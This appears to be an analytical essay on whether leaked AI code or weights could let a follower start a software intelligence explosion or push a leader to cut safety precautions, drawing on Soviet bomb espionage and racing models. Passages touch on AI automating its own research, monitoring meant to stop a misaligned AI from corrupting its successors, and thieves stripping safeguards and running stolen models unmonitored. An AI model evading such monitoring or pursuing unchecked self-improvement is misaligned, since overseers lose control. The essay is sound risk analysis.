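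The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. It was close to a copy of the American design because the political leadership wanted a first test that was sure to work. Soviet physicists already had an idea for a better design. The version they tested in 1951 weighed about half as much and was about twice as powerful.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and that without it the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Both figures depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the spying. The spying also helped persuade Soviet leaders to start a serious programme, and that effect is hard to separate from the time saved.

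The Soviet Union tested its bomb more than four years after Fuchs described the American one. The United States had taken less time than that to build its own after starting the Manhattan Project in 1942. The main reason for the Soviet delay was a shortage of uranium. A plutonium bomb needs a reactor to make the plutonium, and the reactor needs a large amount of uranium, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945. Soviet teams searching occupied Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, thought this find had saved about a year.

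Even so, the first Soviet experimental reactor did not start until December 1946, and the first production reactor not until June 1948. The plutonium for the test bomb was not ready until 1949. For much of that time, a better description of the bomb would not have made the test happen much sooner.

Secrecy also made the stolen material less useful. Kurchatov could show it to very few colleagues and could not be sure it was genuine, so Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements. An AI developer that stole a training recipe might also have to check parts of it, although it could test many ideas on small models within days.

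A follower without enough chips would face a delay similar to the one the Soviet Union faced for lack of uranium. Fuchs's drawings did not give the Soviet Union more uranium, but a stolen algorithm that is three times as efficient would help a follower as much as tripling its chips, provided the algorithm works at the follower's scale.

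## Could a second team use it to start an intelligence explosion?

The direct route is for a follower to use leaked material to build a system that takes over AI research and begins to improve itself. A leak doesn't supply chips, so the follower would have to do this mostly with the chips it already has. The relevant case is therefore a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips. As software improves, the same chips can run more and better AI researchers, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. An explosion happens if the first effect is stronger.

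### When progress feeds itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the two effects, starting from when AI can do every task in AI research. Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

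Now suppose each doubling needs only 50 percent more papers than the last, so 2, then 3, then 4.5. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

An explosion requires each doubling of software to need less than twice as many papers as the one before. Forethought expresses this with a parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so the doublings get shorter and lead to an explosion if *r* is above 1, while progress slows down if *r* is below 1. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

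| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| Total, for a 32-fold gain | 300 days | about 73 days |

Even the scenario that fizzles produces a 32-fold gain in under a year, at a time when AI can already do all the research. A follower could therefore do a lot of damage without a true explosion.

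For image recognition, where the data are best, the median estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures mostly exclude new abilities and improvements made after training, and when Forethought included them, its guess was between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when researchers were getting more chips. Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the number of chips is fixed, so the answer remains uncertain.

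A newer model by Tadepalli also leaves the question open. It requires AI to become both more efficient, doing more research with the same compute, and more capable, doing a larger share of the tasks. Returns on both must be above 1, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, but both estimates have wide margins that include values too low for an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

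### The shortage of chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the main objection to a software explosion, which is that researchers have to test their ideas and need chips to do it. If the number of experiments is fixed, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the objection into an equation:

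rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, human or AI. *F* combines *K* and *L* into research effort. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work, and θ is a constant.

The crucial parameter in *F* is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace chips. If σ is above 1, clever planning can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion happens when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, which would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

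σ has been estimated from how four developers changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Using raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean labour could easily replace chips. But leading models grew over those years, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model needed more and more compute. Counting such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was about zero, which would mean labour could not replace experiments at all.

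We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 percent of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

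Forethought gives several replies to the objection. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, and OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch bugs before an experiment runs and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. I find the last reply the easiest to test, and researchers have begun to test it.

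Training time is a related obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train three times faster and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion more than prevent it.

### A follower with a tenth of the chips

In these models, a follower with all of the leader's code and a tenth of its chips could start an intelligence explosion if the leader could, because the condition for one does not depend on how many chips a team owns. The leak changes the follower's starting point, but it doesn't affect the condition, because it does not change how quickly ideas get harder to find.

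But the follower would be much slower. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The follower could run tens of thousands, and only a tenth as many experiments of a given size. In Whitfill and Wu's basic equation, cutting both copies and experiments to a tenth cuts research effort to a tenth, whatever the value of σ. If λ is 1, each doubling takes the follower ten times as long as the leader, and the 73 days in the table become two years. If large groups duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, each doubling takes only about three times as long.

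So the follower would lose badly to a leader running the same process. The direct route is dangerous mainly when the leader is holding back, as the careful team does in the original version of the worry. The follower's slowness would then give the leader time for safety work. With λ at 1, the leader could spend ten months on it before the follower had doubled its software once.

All this assumes the follower already has a model that can do the research, which code alone does not supply. At the growth rates used earlier to estimate how many months a theft saves, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips is about ten months behind, even with all of the leader's algorithms. A follower that stole only code would have to make up that gap before its own model was good enough, while one that also stole the weights could start as soon as it had them running.

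### How far AI has taken over AI research

No company has announced an AI that can do all of its research, and the closest measurements cover only parts of the job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. This separated judgement from programming skill. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited for the study tried each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

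The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run by the model cost $282, while a human expert cost $9,123, including salary. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

That supports the reply to the compute objection, because better choices did reduce the need for chips. But final scores, not adjusted for how much compute a model used, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. The tasks were also small, and each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

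None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this isn't proof that AI can't do original research. Most entries from the experts and from the best models combined known methods. Models were clearly weaker at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

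Companies report a similar mixture. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the true gain. In a standard test of speeding up a small training program, Anthropic's models made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

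In another experiment, Anthropic gave its agents the open safety problem of how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic wrote that AI still has large gaps in choosing goals and cannot yet design its own successor without people.

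OpenAI also reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60 percent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7 on that index. Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models rose about 16 points. That comes to 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold, and the staff probably overestimated the gain.

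However, the threshold is sensitive to the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Ho's current best guess, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the same 9 percent would exceed it. According to the paper, the gain per point is also likely to rise. Its evidence includes OpenAI's report that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

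### Using code that someone else wrote

A follower with the leader's code can now ask AI agents how it works. This weakens the earlier argument that stolen code isn't worth much because unwritten know-how stays with the leader's researchers.

One piece of evidence is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. Anthropic also describes an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work the company says would normally have taken two or three days.

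A thief's engineers would face similar problems with a leaked training program. They could have agents trace what each part does, replace calls to the leader's internal tools and rewrite the code for different chips. Agents would help less with working out why the code was written as it was. A leaked program may come without the data and the results to check against that published papers provide. If no document explains why the leader chose a certain setting, an agent can guess or run an experiment, which takes chips. The agent may also mistake a chance result for a real effect, given the weakness Jaffe and Sherburn found.

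So unwritten knowledge still protects the leader somewhat, but a follower who lacks it now makes up for it more with compute than with expert labour. This change most helps followers with plenty of chips.

### Three possible recipients

**A rival frontier company** already has chips, engineers, training code and a strong model. Leaked code would give it a few methods it had not found and spare it some failed experiments. It would not normally need the weights, unless the leader had an unreleased model that could automate research and the rival had nothing similar. Stealing those weights would give the rival automated AI researchers almost at once. Of the three recipients, a rival company is the most able to start an explosion and probably depends on a leak the least. It would also have to hide the theft from courts and from employees who might later work elsewhere.

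**A state programme** has less to fear from a lawsuit than a company does, and it can pool the chips of several companies. If the country's own developers are only months behind, leaked code helps it about as much as it helps a rival company. If they are years behind, they would have to train a competitive model before they could automate research, and they may not have enough chips to do that. Weights would help such a state much more than code. It could run the stolen model immediately, on as many chips as it could gather, and use the model and any leaked code together to build the next one, so each leak would make the other more useful.

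**A small group with rented chips** could do little with training code. Renting 1,000 H100s would cost $1.8 million a month at the hourly rate of $2.50 per chip that Jaffe and Sherburn used. If the leader had the equivalent of a million H100s, it would have a thousand times as many as the group. A doubling that took the leader a month would then take the group 83 years if λ is 1, or more than two and a half years if λ is 0.5. With stolen weights, the group wouldn't need to train a model, but the doubling would take just as long. The group would do better to wait for other people's improvements to become public.

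Small groups can still do useful research. Many people could afford the $18,000 that Anthropic's agents spent, and a leaked agent program or fine-tuning method might make such projects more productive. But a self-sustaining process would require far more than one good result. A small group could start an intelligence explosion only if dangerous capabilities became far cheaper, as in Bergal's scenario of a vulnerable world.

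### Would the recipient be less careful?

The direct route also assumes that the recipient takes less care than the leader would have, and there is good reason to expect this of a thief. Forethought suggests that a company should have strong security, monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and outside approval for major decisions before it lets AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, perhaps five times the recent pace. A thief could adopt the security and monitoring in secret, but could hardly ask for outside approval without exposing the theft.

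A team working with stolen code would also have a reason to keep quiet when one of its models behaves strangely, because a warning could expose the theft. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards more easily than a customer could, and run it where nobody is monitoring. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the same point about open-weight models. The leader can't cut off a thief as it could a dangerous customer, because the stolen copy runs on somebody else's computers.

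Published comparisons give the premise some support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F. The same three companies ranked highest again in December. So a leak from one of them to a lower-graded developer could give powerful methods to a less careful team.

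But the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and a company can take precautions without publishing them, or publish precautions that it later drops. The top companies' grades are also close. Anthropic's C+ and Google DeepMind's C− are weak evidence that the world would be in much more danger if Google DeepMind obtained Anthropic's code. And in July no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, the kind of care that matters most here, so the leader may not be careful enough even if it is more careful than its followers.

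A recipient also has selfish reasons to be careful. A government that wants AI for its army or police needs the system to obey, and may fear losing control of it more than a company does. Stolen code can help it keep control, because some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, make a model both useful and easier to control. A thief that took the leader's whole training program would also get its safety training, and would have to choose to leave it out.

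The premise is weakest for the rival companies best able to use a leak, at least when they are close to the leader in both ability and safety practice. It is more convincing for criminals and small groups, but they lack the chips. States are the hardest case because some have both the chips and the motive to steal. The index grades only companies, and outsiders have no comparable way to find out what precautions a secret government programme takes.

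## Does a smaller lead make developers less careful?

The indirect route is that the leader takes less care because its lead has shrunk. This is hard to observe because a company that cuts a test short has little reason to announce why. The evidence comes mostly from mathematical models, plus one experiment in which volunteers played a simplified AI race for money.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team has a capability, *c*, which reflects its talent, money and knowledge. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so they count against its score:

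score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

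Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can cut its own precautions until it wins. Because it starts *D* behind, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth about *s* − *D*. The follower accepts defeat as long as

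(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If a leak cut the lead to 0.2 and the leader stayed at 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would be worth more to it than the 0.4 it gets from losing. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster to 60 percent.

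The leader still wins, so the disaster would happen in the laboratory that lost the code. The follower's expected payoff also falls, from 0.4 to 0.2, because the leader's response makes everyone less safe.

The size of the effect depends on how hostile the teams are.

| Enmity | Risk of disaster with a lead of 0.4 | Risk after a leak halves the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
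| 0.8 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |

The leak adds the most risk when rivals are moderately hostile to each other, because friendly rivals stay careful even after the leak and bitter rivals had already given up many of their precautions.

The effect of a smaller lead also depends on how much safety precautions would delay the leader. The model measures capability in the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.4 means that the leader could take 40 percent of all possible precautions without falling behind. In the earlier estimate of the time a theft saves, stealing all the leader's algorithms cut a 10-month lead to about 5 months. If full precautions would delay the leader by 25 months, the lead would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, as in the example. But if full precautions took only 10 months, the lead would fall from 1 to 0.5, and a leader with an enmity of 0.5 could still take all of them. Nobody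 knows how long full precautions would take for an AI that can improve itself.

Enmity is partly about money, which companies can share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by every team to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a team, because the winner keeps less. If the teams pledged half the prize and valued the donated money as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 0.5 would have the same effect as one of 0.25. In the example, the leader would return to a safety level of 0.8 even after the leak.

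### Who knows about the leak

The calculation above assumes both teams know the new size of the lead, which rules out unnoticed thefts and false alarms. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman don't consider these cases, but their payoffs can be applied to both. The table keeps enmity at 0.5 and assumes the follower correctly predicts the leader's choice.

| Case | Leader's safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster |
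|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| Leak that both teams know about | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| Leak that the leader doesn't notice | 0.8 | Follower, at just under 0.6 | 40% |
| False alarm | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |

In this model, an unnoticed theft is less dangerous than one the leader knows about, because the leader has no reason to cut its precautions. A false alarm is as dangerous as a real leak. However, the thief wins when the theft goes unnoticed, and the model leaves out any further harm a thief might do with a powerful AI that works.

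Countries have sometimes raced because they were mistaken about a rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. When the Americans learned of their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

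### Why more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the precipice* also has a separate result about information, which doesn't require anyone's capability to change. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in ability matter more than the speed a team gains by skipping precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then compare three conditions for *n* teams:

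- **No information.** No team knows any capability, even its own, so every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability, and the leader chooses *D*/*e*, up to 1.

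Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks for two teams:

| Setting | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's ability, including its own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. If each team knows only its own ability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team's ability is public, even a strong leader takes risks when the second team is close. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when enmity between the teams is high and ability matters a lot, but it can be safer when enmity is low and ability matters little.

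Besides shrinking the lead, leaked code can make developers less careful by showing the follower how advanced the leader is. A follower that finds itself far behind might give up, but one that finds itself close behind has a reason to hurry, and so does the leader if it learns what the follower saw.

A leak could also bring another team into the race. With public information, a third team would raise the risk in the first row of the table from 42 to 53 percent, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. With private information, an extra team can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

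All these results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Another is that teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other afterwards. The results also assume that only the winner's precautions matter and that every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a model more useful. Later researchers have changed several of these assumptions and reached some different conclusions.

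### When the leader can lose by bad luck

Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes makes a discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the team with the higher score win only with some probability:

chance that team 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (score 1 − score 2)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, both developers are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit, the one with the higher score always wins, as in the original model. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 77 percent chance if *m* is 6.

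Solving their equations for the worked leak, with an enmity of 0.5, gives a smaller rise in risk. With *m* at 6, the leader's safety level falls from 0.95 to 0.77, and the risk of disaster rises from 12 to 28 percent, compared with 20 to 60 percent in the original model. With *m* at 2, both teams take every precaution before and after the leak, because skipping some would barely improve their chances. The original model is therefore an extreme case, and a leak need not make the leader less careful if luck matters enough.

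Luck also affects whether public information is riskier than private information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it was riskier only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, with lower *m*, the benefit of learning that one team is far ahead outweighed the danger of learning that the teams are close.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when researchers know which steps lead to the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States was spending heavily to build one first. Leaked experiment results could similarly make an AI race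 more decisive, since a follower that knows which methods work depends less on luck. The same leak might also shrink the lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each team then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less from disaster. If neither team knows its capability, their enmity is 0.9, and winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, the teams choose only 55 percent of the safety they would choose if the loser ran no such tests, unless the upper limit of 1 on safety applies. This variant fits AI better than the original assumption, since a trailing developer could lose control of a system it is testing before anyone has won.

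### The follower may become more careful

If a leak narrows the leader's lead, the follower may become less desperate and take fewer risks. The original model hardly allows for this effect. In the worked example, the follower's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after the leak, because the follower stays just close enough to threaten the leader.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a different conclusion with a model in which teams can wait and learn how to use a technology safely. In this model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up can create a new danger. But a hostile, fairly capable follower may use the technology while it is still behind, and in that case, catching up lowers the shared risk.

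On this account, the worst leak might be one that closes only part of the gap, so that a hostile follower is still behind but has a chance of winning. Most real code leaks would probably close only part of the gap, because they don't supply chips.

Only one experiment has tested much of this directly with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each volunteer played a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

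The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's position and previous choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but the rates were about the same, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64.0 percent. A separate test of the volunteers' willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

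The result in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each one-step drop in a player's lead, or step further behind, raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (coefficient on lead −0.296, p = 0.048).

This is weak evidence. The effect is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113). The estimated effect reverses after a player had chosen Unsafe, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, being ahead had no significant effect.

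The other player's behaviour was a much better predictor. A player who had just chosen Safe had 84 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This suggests a leader might react more strongly to a rival that is visibly cutting corners than to a smaller lead. But earlier choices in such a game influence everything that follows, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as proof of causation.

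Even if the effect of position is real, it is opposite for the leader and the follower. Suppose a leak reduced the gap between two players from two steps to one, after a round in which both had chosen Safe. The estimate implies that the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe would rise by about a third and the follower's would fall by about a quarter. The two changes would roughly cancel out if both players' choices mattered equally. The leak would still be harmful if the danger came mainly from the winner, since the leader is more likely to win.

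The experiment also leaves out the risk of a disaster that everyone shares. A player who took risks could lose only his own earnings, a few pounds at most. Executives and government officials risk far more, and they have staff, laws and reputations to consider.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and found that different models responded differently to their position in the race. Some models could recite the rules but made mistakes about the state of the race, so their choices may not show how they would behave in a real race.

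A leader could also help a follower on purpose and get something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. A leak gives the follower discoveries without any such promise, and may leave the leader with less to offer later.

### Can rivals hold back over time?

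Real developers watch their rivals and adjust their precautions over time, which may allow them to slow down together. In September 2026, Amodei and several other heads of AI companies supported a slower pace of development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two companies that care only about profit would slow down together.

In the model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, *g*, which is slower than full-speed development. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster, and the risk can grow as that gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever. Until then, a company's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β.

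Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as unattractive as the changing risk does. They compare it with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g)α

If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower threshold, the companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown, because each would gain by racing even if its rival raced in response. Above the upper threshold, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company would do better to hold back for a while even against a rival that never slows down.

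Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on what the companies expect from each other. They would both be better off holding back, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns slightly more by racing immediately (0.3448) than by waiting for the rival to catch up first (0.3396), so the race continues.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If safety knowledge advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies would hold back at a much lower level of danger.

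Fudenberg and Koh don't study leaks, but their model leads to a different conclusion from the worked example. If both companies are already racing at full speed, a leak can't make the leader go faster. In the equilibrium where the companies hold back, the leader either pauses or advances at the pace of safety knowledge while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. A leak that closed part of the gap would shorten the time the follower needs to catch up, which might make it easier for the leader to hold back.

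That benefit depends on each company being able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that secretly speeds up during the delay gains a lead equal to the length of the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), a six-month delay would let a company build a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival could respond.

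If the effective hazard is very low, the companies can't agree to hold back, however short the delay is. If it is high enough, they can, even with a long delay. If it is in between and the risk never rises above a certain limit, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside companies and report on unreleased models, which would shorten or remove the delay.

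If a follower steals a method, the leader can't tell whether the follower has built it into an unreleased model, and the follower has a strong incentive to hide it. Even a leader willing to slow down might therefore keep going, in case the follower is closer than it looks.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, where knowing less about rivals makes everyone safer. Teams in that paper's model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use the information to check that a rival is still taking precautions, and to respond if it isn't. The repeated version is probably more realistic, because AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely. But an intelligence explosion could be fast enough to leave little time for a response, and the one-choice model would then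 be a better guide.

Another way to test the indirect route is to ask how much developers hurry because they want to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they agree on the common pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent.

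Gan then removes the commercial prize for arriving first. This closes more than 90 percent of the gap between the two risks, but the share is smaller if he first makes each company bear the full danger it creates. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead, the prize would account for 44 percent.

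These results are consistent with the idea that fear of losing first place makes developers less careful. But Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies put half their computing power into research, so part of the rivalry the model measures was built in. The companies are also equal, so the model can't show what happens when a leader loses part of its lead.

### A fictional theft

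*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) illustrates how the indirect route might look. It is a forecast written as a story, so it can't be evidence for the idea. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026.

In the story, Chinese spies have stolen OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, and sometimes its code, for years without causing a crisis. Russian spies steal secrets too, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The thieves copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic, and OpenBrain tells the White House.

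The theft makes both sides feel they are in an arms race. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the attacks fail to do serious damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to develop Agent-3, which is better at coding than any human.

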